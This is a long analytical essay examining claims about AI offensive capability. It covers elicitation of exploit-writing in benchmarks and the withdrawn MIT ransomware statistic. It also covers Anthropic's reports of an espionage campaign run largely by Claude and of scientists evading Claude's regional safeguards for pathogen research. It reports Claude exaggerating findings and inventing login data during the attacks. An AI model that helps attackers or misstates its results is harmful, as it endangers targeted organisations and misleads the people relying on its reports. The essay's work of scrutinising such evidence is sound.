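On buffer overflows, the tools mattered far more than the extra attempts. With 20 attempts allowed in both cases, the score was five times as high with the tools as without them. The task requires exact arithmetic about where data sits in memory, and a model that must answer immediately has to guess. With a debugger, it can check how far off its guess was and adjust.

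On the advanced tests, the tools made little difference unless the model could try repeatedly. A first attempt often pursues the wrong idea, and Glazunov and Brand found that models explored different ideas better by starting again than by switching ideas partway through an attempt. Repeated attempts work well in hacking because a crash shows which one succeeded. Someone with 20 plans for a biological weapon has no comparable way to find the one that would work. Unlike attempts on a practice program, repeated attempts on a company's live system could alert its defenders.

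The third row shows the scores after Glazunov and Brand corrected a mistake in Meta's tests. Random generation had prevented memorisation, but some of the programs contained an unintended and much easier way to cause a crash. After they removed it, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

Small changes in elicitation had large effects. Meta did not tell the model that it needed to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the 20-attempt score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model rose from at most 0.26 to 0.72. They expected that the same sentence would also have helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had gained almost nothing from the tools on buffer overflows.

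Meta's low scores were therefore accurate for the conditions it chose, but they did not show what the models could do. Daniel Kang, the senior member of the Illinois group, made a similar complaint that month, telling IT Brew that AI companies underestimated their models by testing them as chatbots with no access to the system under attack. His own group had made a different mistake, but it had avoided Meta's by giving its agent tools and five attempts.

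Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to researchers' daily work, and did not claim that models had become dangerous. Every test program contained a flaw and showed the model where to send its input, whereas much of a real researcher's work is deciding where to look. Their practical conclusion about the models of 2024 was therefore close to Meta's, but they did not base it on scores from a test that gave models no tools.

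### The claims after 2024

In February 2026 OpenAI ran CVE-Bench on GPT-5.3-Codex without giving it the vulnerability descriptions or the applications' source code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model succeeded in 90 percent of single attempts. Zhu and colleagues' best GPT-4o agent had reached 13 percent with five attempts per task, and OpenAI's previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had reached 87 percent. OpenAI could run only 34 of the 40 tasks. Its own specialists considered the flaws relatively straightforward, and it cautioned that web applications are only part of the risk. Rohlf's point about contamination applies again, since the flaws had been public since 2024 and may have been in the model's training data.

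OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so. As with biology in 2025, this was a precaution.

Sean Heelan, a specialist in exploit development, ran an experiment in 2026 that avoided both of Rohlf's main objections. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he gave two AI agents a flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript code. The flaw had no public exploit to copy, and Heelan released the code and raw data. Both agents produced working exploits by reading the source code, debugging and trial and error, much as Glazunov and Brand had recommended. They solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. This is good evidence that models had acquired the ability Rohlf said nobody had demonstrated, though a test on one flaw cannot show how widely it applies.

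Models also quickly got better at exploiting published flaws, the subject of the first Illinois paper. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. It reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The security company Forescout, which benefits from concern about attacks, found in 2026 that half the models it tested could produce exploits, while 93 percent had failed such tasks a year earlier.

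Better elicitation still raises scores, and it can reveal ability that more attempts alone would miss. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on a later version of CVE-Bench without giving it the flaw descriptions. It solved about 20 percent of the tasks whether it had four attempts or sixteen. When their system rewrote the agent's instructions and tools after each failure, the figure rose to 37.5 percent with at most sixteen attempts.

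Rohlf does not appear to have revised either critique. He limited his main claim to the models of the time, so later results do not refute it. His statement that AI helps defenders "orders of magnitude" more than attackers was much broader, and he gave no measurements to support it.

Google's researchers changed their assessment as their results improved. By November 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. According to Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, it found a previously unreported memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, early enough for it to be fixed before release. The team now said that models with the right tools "can perform vulnerability research". But it added, in a passage quoted by Hasnain in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, that a fuzzer, a conventional program that tests software with varied inputs, would probably be at least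 as effective if tailored to the target. By August 2026 OpenAI's researchers had used a specialised model to find two unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

Meta did not change its view at first. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), published two months after Naptime, found that the company's largest model, Llama 3 405B, did better than the models it was compared with but had no "breakthrough exploitation capabilities".

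*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still repeats the 87 percent figure, in an account of autonomous hacking that mentions neither the search engine nor the public exploits. The survey also describes the software flaws used in the group's second study as unpublished and previously unknown, although every one had a CVE number.

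## The withdrawn paper on AI-driven ransomware

In April 2025, a research group at MIT and the company Safe Security published a paper reporting that AI was behind 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt or steal a victim's files and demand payment. This figure described what criminals do with AI, which may differ from what a model can do to a practice computer in a hacking test. It circulated for about half a year before two security specialists, Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins, objected that the paper gave no evidence for it. MIT removed the paper within days and promised an update, but none appears to have followed.

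### How the paper counted attacks

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) reported 2,811 ransomware incidents and attributed 2,272 of them (80.83 percent) to "AI-enabled" groups. Michael Siegel directs Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, and Sander Zeijlemaker is a research affiliate there. Their co-authors, Vidit Baxi and Sharavanan Raajah, worked for Safe Security, which Baxi co-founded.

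The four authors decided which groups used AI and then counted every attack by those groups. Nothing in the paper suggests they looked for signs of AI in individual attacks, yet its summary states that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

An invented example shows how this method inflates a percentage. Three gangs carry out 1,000 attacks in a year. Gangs A and B occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email, and gang C never does.

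| Gang | Attacks | Attacks in which the gang used AI | Attacks counted if the gang is labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 10 | 500 |
| B | 300 | 6 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 16 (1.6 percent) | 800 (80 percent) |

The 80 percent figure depends mostly on how many attacks the labelled gangs carry out. If gang A doubled its attacks by recruiting more people, the figure would rise to 87 percent even if nobody used AI more than before.

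The real count was just as sensitive to a single label. LockBit accounted for 815 of the attacks, so if Siegel and colleagues mislabeled only LockBit, the share would fall from 81 to 52 percent.

The percentage also has the wrong denominator. The paper gives 2,811 as the number of all recorded incidents in 2023 and 2024, but in a later table the same number is the total of 2024 attacks by ten groups, all of which the paper calls "AI associated". The numerator, 2,272, counts the attacks by eight of those groups and omits the 539 by the other two, Play and Medusa. Because the total leaves out every other ransomware gang, the result should have been 100 percent by the paper's own labels. Elsewhere the paper says that the top ten groups carried out almost 80 percent of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight groups' share was about 65 percent, whether or not they used AI.

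### The objections to the evidence

Beaumont, who later also criticised a report by Anthropic, investigates cyberattacks for a living and monitors ransomware groups. Hutchins also tracks these groups for work and is well known for stopping the spread of the WannaCry ransomware in 2017. Both work in the security industry, which stood to gain from alarm about AI, so they were arguing against its commercial interest.

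They mainly objected that the paper gave no evidence that the groups used AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) quotes Beaumont calling the findings "almost complete nonsense" and saying that the claim was untrue of many groups he monitored. Hutchins wrote on LinkedIn that he had personally tracked many of them and could testify that they did not use AI. The paper lists 29 groups as using AI, but the sentence introducing the list, which seems meant to explain why those groups were chosen, breaks off in the middle.

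One label had some support. The FunkSec group had probably used generative AI to help develop ransomware, according to *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine. But FunkSec carried out only 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6 percent.

Hutchins also objected to how the paper defined "AI-enabled". As he read it, a group counted if it was known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". That would include a gang that translates a ransom note with a chatbot instead of a translation website, which gains it almost nothing. Siegel and colleagues never define the term, but they write that AI is now "automating entire attack sequences", which is a much stronger claim. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the leading gangs already write their own code well, so they might use AI to improve that code or to write deceptive emails.

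The paper's examples of AI-powered malware included programs that had disappeared years earlier. Beaumont singled out Emotet, which criminals used to install other malicious software. Hutchins noted that several of the groups had disappeared before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model. The paper describes WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as "AI-powered self-propagating attacks", although a program needs no AI to copy itself from one computer to another. It also attributes LockBit's practice of attacking at night, at weekends and on holidays to AI, although an ordinary timer could schedule such attacks.

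This defunct malware is not among the ten groups in the count, so removing it would not change the 80.83 percent figure. But the examples suggest that the authors mistook ordinary automation for AI, and they may have made the same mistake when they labelled the groups.

Beaumont also objected that the paper cited reports by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as evidence of AI use when those reports never mentioned AI. This was the most damaging of the specific objections because, in the paper's list of the eight groups, a CISA report is the only source for LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, which together account for three quarters of the supposedly AI-driven attacks. The source for Akira, which accounts for another 314 attacks, was a web page whose title predicted that the group would "unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", but the attacks the authors counted took place in an earlier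 year.

### The ties to Safe Security

Beaumont's remaining objection concerned a conflict of interest. Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* web page listed Siegel, the director of the MIT group, as a member in 2025, but the paper did not disclose this. The title page did name Safe Security as Baxi's and Raajah's employer, so readers could tell that a security company had taken part.

Safe Security had a clear interest in the subject. Its *About Us* page advertises AI agents that measure and manage the risk of cyberattacks, and mentions joint research with MIT in 2018 and $70 million of new investment in 2025. In other publicity, the company described its predictive models as "co-developed with MIT". The paper recommended AI tools that quantify risk, citing a Safe Security blog post about the company's own product, though it also warned that AI tools alone would not be enough.

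Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's research is funded mainly by member companies, which normally contribute $45,000 a year, according to the group's *Join Us* page. This gives the group a reason to study what worries executives, whether or not Safe Security was a member.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check the evidence for a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If the evidence about the eight groups had been good, the figure would have stood, with a footnote disclosing Siegel's advisory role. Readers who don't know about a conflict are less likely to check the evidence, and many who would have been wary of a statistic from a security company probably trusted this one because it came from MIT. Hutchins saw this as part of a wider trend of technology companies disguising marketing as academic research. The errors are also consistent with carelessness, and neither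 critic needed to prove an intention to mislead.

### From publication to withdrawal

The paper is dated 10 April 2025. Six weeks later, at the MIT group's conference for its members, the group's other director, Stuart Madnick, said that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. *AI and Cybersecurity*, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's summary of the event, introduces this remark with "not surprisingly". Baxi spoke on a panel that Siegel moderated.

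Coverage widened in September. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote on the security site SecureWorld that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and rested on comprehensive real-world data. Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, warned that criminals were adopting AI faster than the industry had predicted. The news site Mugglehead reported the figure alongside a recent case in which a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from dozens of victims. That case may have made the statistic seem more plausible, but one case doesn't show how common such attacks are.

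MIT Sloan also promoted the paper in its own article, headlined "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which reproduces parts of a report by The Register. The original count was of groups that had supposedly used AI at some time, for some purpose, not of attacks that used it.

Beaumont and Hutchins published their criticisms in the autumn. MIT Sloan then replaced the paper with a notice that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* called this a retraction, while Infosecurity Magazine described it as temporary. MIT Sloan did not say in the notice that the figure was wrong.

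Siegel said that he and his co-authors were working as fast as possible on a new version. According to TechRadar, he said the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more in ransomware attacks, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which had already reported a measurement to two decimal places.

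The school also rewrote its article. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, keeps Siegel's advice and the warnings about AI. In an editor's note, the school says it removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note was still there in May 2026.

No revised paper appears to have come out by early December 2026, more than a year after the withdrawal. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the last quarter of 2025, mentions neither the paper nor its removal. It describes a different study, by Madnick and Angelica Marotta, of more than 70 documented cyber incidents related to AI. Such a collection cannot show what share of all attacks involve AI, but other researchers can check each case.

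### Why the dispute ended quickly

Siegel and colleagues had made a claim about past attacks by named groups, so people who had investigated those attacks could compare it with their own findings. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that incident response companies keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched flaws in network equipment. Critics of studies on biological weapons have no comparable records, because so few attacks have taken place.

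Published reports supported Beaumont. In *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, a post for the security company Socket, Gooding cited the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Both indicated that criminals were experimenting with AI but that most ransomware attacks were not AI-driven.

Investigators can often tell from incident data that an attacker used a stolen password, but usually not whether the attacker had asked a chatbot for advice beforehand. The data are therefore good evidence against the claim that AI ran most of the attacks from start to finish, but much weaker evidence that the gangs never used it. Hutchins said that many groups did not use AI, which an outsider cannot normally establish, and neither he nor Beaumont published records for each group.

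It was up to Siegel and colleagues, not their critics, to support the figure, and anyone could look up the CISA reports and see whether they mentioned AI. Without the labels on the eight groups, the paper had no result left. The 2022 commentary on toxic molecules still had a result even if most of the criticism was right, because the software had produced the list. The ransomware paper was also easy to withdraw, because it was a working paper on MIT's own website and no journal had to investigate it.

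### Criminals' use of AI since the withdrawal

The withdrawal removed a bad estimate but did not replace it with a better one. It did not show that criminals made little use of AI in 2024, and it has even less bearing on how they use the much stronger models of 2026. The sceptical article in Infosecurity Magazine itself cited a forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an attack more effective.

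More recent evidence comes from an event the same MIT group held in June 2026, when Siegel was still a director. The programme, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Cybersecurity and the Next Wave of AI Systems* (2026), describes a keynote by Yisroel Mirsky, who runs an offensive AI laboratory at Ben-Gurion University. The keynote drew on 141 interviews with crime syndicate insiders to examine how AI is "beginning to industrialize" scams and the manipulation of victims.

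Interviews can uncover uses of AI that leave no trace on a victim's computer, which are the main gap in the incident data. But insiders may exaggerate, and these interviews concerned scams more than ransomware. To estimate the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI, researchers would have to randomly sample incidents and record what each investigation found, including cases in which nobody could tell whether AI was involved.

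## Company reports of misuse that outsiders could not check

Anyone who doubted the MIT ransomware paper could look up the reports it cited. AI companies publish accounts of how criminals and governments misuse their models, but the evidence is mostly customers' conversations, which only the company holds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Security specialists doubted that the AI had done so much. Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons. A biodefence scholar replied that the research was not suspicious in itself and that nobody could tell whether it was linked to a weapons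 programme.

### What the 80 to 90 percent measured

Anthropic noticed the spying campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its 13-page report on 13 November. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it found, and contacted the authorities and some of the affected organisations.

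Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group broke into one in six of its roughly 30 targets. Some news coverage confused targets with breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, which was otherwise careful, began by saying that Anthropic had reported at least 30 breaches.

The percentage refers to "tactical work", the individual steps of an intrusion. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to attacking them, and decided which data to take. Anthropic estimated that these human tasks made up 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In its announcement for general readers, as quoted by Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, the company dropped the word "tactical" and credited AI with 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign".

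Anthropic wrote that the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity supported its figure, but it did not explain what it had counted. It gave times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the working time in these examples was between 86 and 99 percent. Its share might be even higher if measured by requests, because Claude made several every second at its busiest.

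Claude's share of the work also depends on when the count begins. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the software framework that directed Claude was the hardest part, and that people had to do it. Suppose, for illustration, that the operators spent 400 hours building the framework and 20 hours supervising the attacks, while Claude worked for 180 hours. Claude would have done 90 percent of the work during the attacks but only 30 percent of the work on the whole project.

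Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it could not have measured the whole project. Its records are good evidence of how much Claude did but much weaker evidence of how much the operators did without it, and calculating Claude's percentage of the work requires both amounts.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings" and sometimes made up data. The model reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which the company called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. CyberScoop found at least four points in the report's diagram of the campaign where a person checked Claude's output or sent the model back to work. Claude could have carried out 90 percent of the steps even if many of them achieved nothing.

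### The missing evidence

Kevin Beaumont, one of the two specialists who had challenged the ransomware paper, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. Other organisations can search their own networks for these traces of an attacker, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. CyberScoop quotes him as saying "there's nothing in the report" for defenders who wanted something to act on.

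The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a pseudonymous specialist in offensive security called djnn, who said threat reports usually include indicators, the names of the attackers' tools and recommendations for defenders. According to djnn, Anthropic had supplied none of these, and little of its report could be verified. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the threat intelligence company Intel 471, made a similar complaint to Information Age. He wanted to hear from one of the 30 targets, which could have confirmed an attack without relying on Anthropic's records.

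The Stack contrasted the report with one from October 2025 by the security company Volexity. Volexity had published indicators when it accused another group, also believed to have links to China, of using language models. It warned that no single clue can prove that an attacker used such a model, and relied on a combination that included the speed of the campaign and some nonsensical decisions by the attackers.

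Volexity's caution also shows that indicators would have settled little in Anthropic's case. Other companies could have used them to protect themselves and to confirm that the intrusions had happened, but not to determine whether Claude or a person had carried out each step, because a victim's computer records a command but not who came up with it.

### Known tools and doubtful autonomy

Beaumont also objected that the attackers' methods were all familiar and that security products could already detect them. Jonathan Allon, a vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the operation a "bog standard attack". Anthropic had already conceded much of this, writing that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and that the new element was how they combined them.

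Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, says in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that familiar tools could still matter because an AI agent apparently replaced the person who would normally operate them. Defenders therefore had nothing new to defend against but had less time to respond. This explanation fits the published facts better than the claim that hacking had been transformed or the claim that nothing had changed.

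Other specialists doubted that Claude had worked with so little help. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, he wanted to see logs of the campaign. He was right to ask for them, but his own experience with chatbots is weak evidence about a group that had built software to direct one. Google's Naptime experiments had already shown that a model can do much better with the right tools.

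In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, described the campaign as "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but raised the same problem, that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done equally well. Critics had asked this baseline question about the early studies on biological weapons. An attacker who replaced an old script with Claude would increase the AI's share of the work without necessarily gaining anything.

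Anthropic came closest to estimating uplift when Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have needed a team of about ten people. If that is right, the group saved a lot of skilled labour. But this was one specialist's judgement, and Klein did not say how many people the group had used, including those who built the framework.

### Commercial motives

Several critics suspected that the report was marketing. The security specialist Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Toby Murray, a computer security specialist at the University of Melbourne, made the milder point that Anthropic had business reasons to publicise both the danger and its ability to counter it.

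Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta competed with Anthropic and let people download its models, so he had an interest in the argument too.

The Stack recalled an earlier overstatement by Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, who claimed in a 2024 post that the company's Opus model could find complex software flaws with very simple instructions. Sean Heelan, the specialist who later tested AI agents on QuickJS, pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and its repair. Clinton replied that the post was for a broad, non-expert audience. The episode is a good reason to ask Anthropic for evidence, but it doesn't show what happened in September 2025.

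Anthropic also had commercial reasons both for and against publicising the case. Disclosing it meant admitting that spies had got past Claude's safeguards, which few companies would choose to advertise. But Anthropic then used the case to argue that security teams should adopt AI for defence, which would be good for its business.

### The specialists who accepted it and Anthropic's replies

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, accepted the central claim. He told Live Science that the attacks were trivial, but that critics of the methods were missing that the AI had largely coordinated the attacks by itself. Arash Shaghaghi, a cybersecurity lecturer at the University of New South Wales, accepted only part of it. He rejected the idea that fully autonomous attacks had suddenly arrived, but thought that AI already let human attackers work much faster and on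 a larger scale.

Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, suspected some exaggeration but found that some details "ring true", including the model's errors and the small number of successes. A company inventing a story to promote its product would have had little reason to include either. These details make it more credible that the campaign took place, but they do not support the exact percentage.

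Some specialists accepted that the attack had happened but had questions about the attacker. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American company's model, since the company could watch what it did, and suggested that the group had wanted to be seen. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had identified the group from its infrastructure, behaviour and choice of targets. The operators kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. These habits are consistent with a salaried team but don't show who employed it. Klein added that he could not disclose all the evidence.

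He also replied to the complaint about indicators, saying that Anthropic had shared them with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had agreed to exchange information with it, but did not want to release them to the general public. This helped the recipients but did little for other defenders. Outsiders still could not check the company's claims themselves, though an unnamed recipient might have done so.

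Anthropic had written in its report that AI executed the attack largely "without human intervention at scale", but Klein described a less autonomous operation. Klein said that people built the framework and reviewed the results before Claude went on to the next stage, and that the operation was not "fully automatic or fully agentic". Many of the critics could have accepted this narrower claim, although Anthropic did not withdraw the percentage.

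The report's broadest prediction was that less experienced and less well-funded groups could now potentially carry out attacks of this kind. This fits badly with Klein's account. The group Anthropic described was professional and well-resourced, and the most difficult part of the campaign had needed skilled people. The campaign was evidence that AI could help experts do more, but it did not test what beginners could do.

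### Later evidence about hacking

In 2026, Anthropic answered some of the criticism of its methods. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published in June, classified a year of cases using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The 2025 report lacked such a classification, which djnn had also expected to find. Anthropic also contributed some of the results to Verizon's annual study of data breaches. A standard classification makes it easier to compare Anthropic's cases with other companies', but it does not let anyone check the underlying conversations.

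The September 2026 report covered attacks Anthropic had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This time the company published indicators for several of the hacking cases, though it did not say that the earlier criticism had prompted the change. Anthropic wrote that the method it had described in November 2025 had since spread to "every class of actors we investigated", from state services to individuals.

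CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarises the main cases, including a Russia-aligned campaign against more than 20 organisations and a lone activist who targeted European political parties. If Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, the 2025 campaign was an early example of something that became common, and the prediction about less well-funded groups was correct.

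Most of this evidence comes from the company that made the original claim, but some of it can be compared with outside findings. Anthropic wrote that its identification of the Russian-aligned group was consistent with public reporting, and that Microsoft had published a report in July on one of the group's methods. Microsoft's report makes the attack itself more credible, but it does not confirm how much of the work AI did, because by Anthropic's description it was about the attackers' method.

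The new report also did not solve the problem of measuring uplift. Anthropic tried to judge it from the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but a company observing criminals has no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI, so it has to estimate how the attackers would have done without it. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one theft of login credentials, which raises the same questions as the 80 to 90 percent figure.

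### Five research projects

The biological part of the September 2026 report described five cases involving working scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The scientists, or the resellers who supplied them, had bypassed the company's geographical restrictions. Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had ever published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons.

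| Research | What Claude did, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, at a military institute | Its safeguards blocked the grant application, but it later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and writing |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour |
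| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and other medicines | Helped build a collection of toxins and software to optimise them |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

The chikungunya project involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The combination of this aim and the military institute made Anthropic suspicious. The scientists were using a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers, and its developers later set it up to send other companies' models the questions Claude would refuse.

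In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's safeguards restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that they had given limited, mostly clerical help. It described the research plan as very early-stage, but also called the case evidence of "active wet-lab research programs" that develop the materials for more dangerous viruses. It inferred from labels and descriptions in the researcher's data that the group probably had samples. That may be right, but the company published little evidence for such a serious conclusion.

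The five cases were also unusual. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It did not say how many of the rest were worrying.

Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions and many scientific details. It wrote that it was not asserting that the scientists "intended harm", and that identifying them could put them in danger. It also wrote that the cases were not evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quoted that passage in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, published by Axios.

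Other coverage was less careful. Vicens and Baptista (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* that the company had broken up attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, conveyed the uncertainty but introduced the cases as "potential plots".

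### Whether the research was suspicious

The main objection came from Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a newsletter article by a doctor, quotes him as saying it was "not possible to determine" what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme.

Koblentz pointed out that all the pathogens in the report already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The involvement of a military institute does not prove that a weapons programme exists, because the US military also funds research on diseases that could affect its troops. To decide whether a project belonged to such a programme, Koblentz would look at the researchers' earlier publications, the institution's links and funding, and any other evidence that the country was developing biological weapons. Anthropic's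 report includes almost none of this information.

The strongest reason for suspicion was that the users had hidden who or where they were. Koblentz agreed that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme but added that the scientists may just have wanted the best tools for their work and careers. Another specialist in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder not to be named because the subject was politically sensitive, also thought the users could have been legitimate researchers getting round the restrictions to have the same help as their American and European colleagues.

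Evading the block is weak evidence of weapons work, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 2 in every 100 biology groups using Claude from blocked countries work for a weapons programme. All 100 have to get round the block, whatever they are studying, so learning that a group did so leaves the probability that it works for a weapons programme at 2 percent. Vague progress reports might be more informative. If they were five times as common among weapons groups as among the others, finding them would raise the probability to about 9 percent. That would justify an investigation, but the group would still probably be innocent.

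Anthropic's best reply is that most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Research that looks harmless, even to the people doing it, may therefore serve a weapons programme. But this argument makes the suspicion very hard to disprove. If an innocent appearance may suggest a sophisticated attacker, no conversation with a chatbot can clear anybody. Koblentz's kind of evidence could, because it comes from outside the conversation.

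Two former officials who read the report before publication found it more convincing. Andrew Weber oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama and is now at the Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute. He told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the report as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

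Both know the subject well, but they were more certain than Anthropic was. Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Weber may have been relying on other knowledge of state programmes, since he also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. Even if that is true, it does not show that these five projects were part of those programmes.

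Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the attempts, but he was more worried that it had acted voluntarily. In his view, the United States had no policy requiring developers to assess models for biological risks to national security. His argument does not depend on what the scientists intended, because a government could need such a policy even if all five projects were harmless.

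Much of what Anthropic did also didn't require proof that anyone was making a weapon. It could ban the accounts simply for breaking its geographical rules. It also concluded that filters alone cannot tell good intentions from bad ones in technical research, and that it should offer its most powerful biological capabilities only to users it has verified. Koblentz's objection weakens any use of the five cases as evidence that states are building biological weapons with AI, but it doesn't weaken that proposal, which rests on the company's inability to judge intentions.

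### What would have settled the disputes

The dispute about the espionage campaign was mainly about how much the AI had done, and outside reviewers could have resolved much of it using Anthropic's logs. They could have agreed on a definition of a step, drawn a random sample of sessions, and recorded whether Claude or a person had decided on each step and whether it worked. Investigators at the affected organisations could then have checked which of Claude's reported successes were real. To estimate uplift, a security team could have attacked a practice network with the group's framework and with conventional automation, and compared the results.

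Instead of publishing the logs, Anthropic could have shown them in confidence to CISA, university researchers or one of the companies that already received its indicators, as developers have done with some outside evaluators. The reviewers could then have published their method and conclusions. They would still not have seen what the operators did without Claude, so they would have estimated the AI's share of the whole project as a range.

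The main dispute in the biology cases was about what the users intended, which the conversations could not settle. Virologists who read the conversations could have judged whether the planned experiments would make a virus more dangerous and how much Claude had helped. To judge the purpose, they would also have needed to know the institution, and perhaps to see intelligence about the country's weapons programmes. If Anthropic disclosed the institution in confidence, a scholar such as Koblentz could examine its publications and funding, but normally only government analysts would have access to the intelligence.

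Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities and other AI companies. But the authorities may never publish a conclusion, and readers would then have to trust them as well as the company. Weber and Monarez reviewed the report, but Volz does not say whether they also saw the conversations. Someone who reads only the report can find a weak argument, but cannot tell whether the company chose and summarised the messages fairly.

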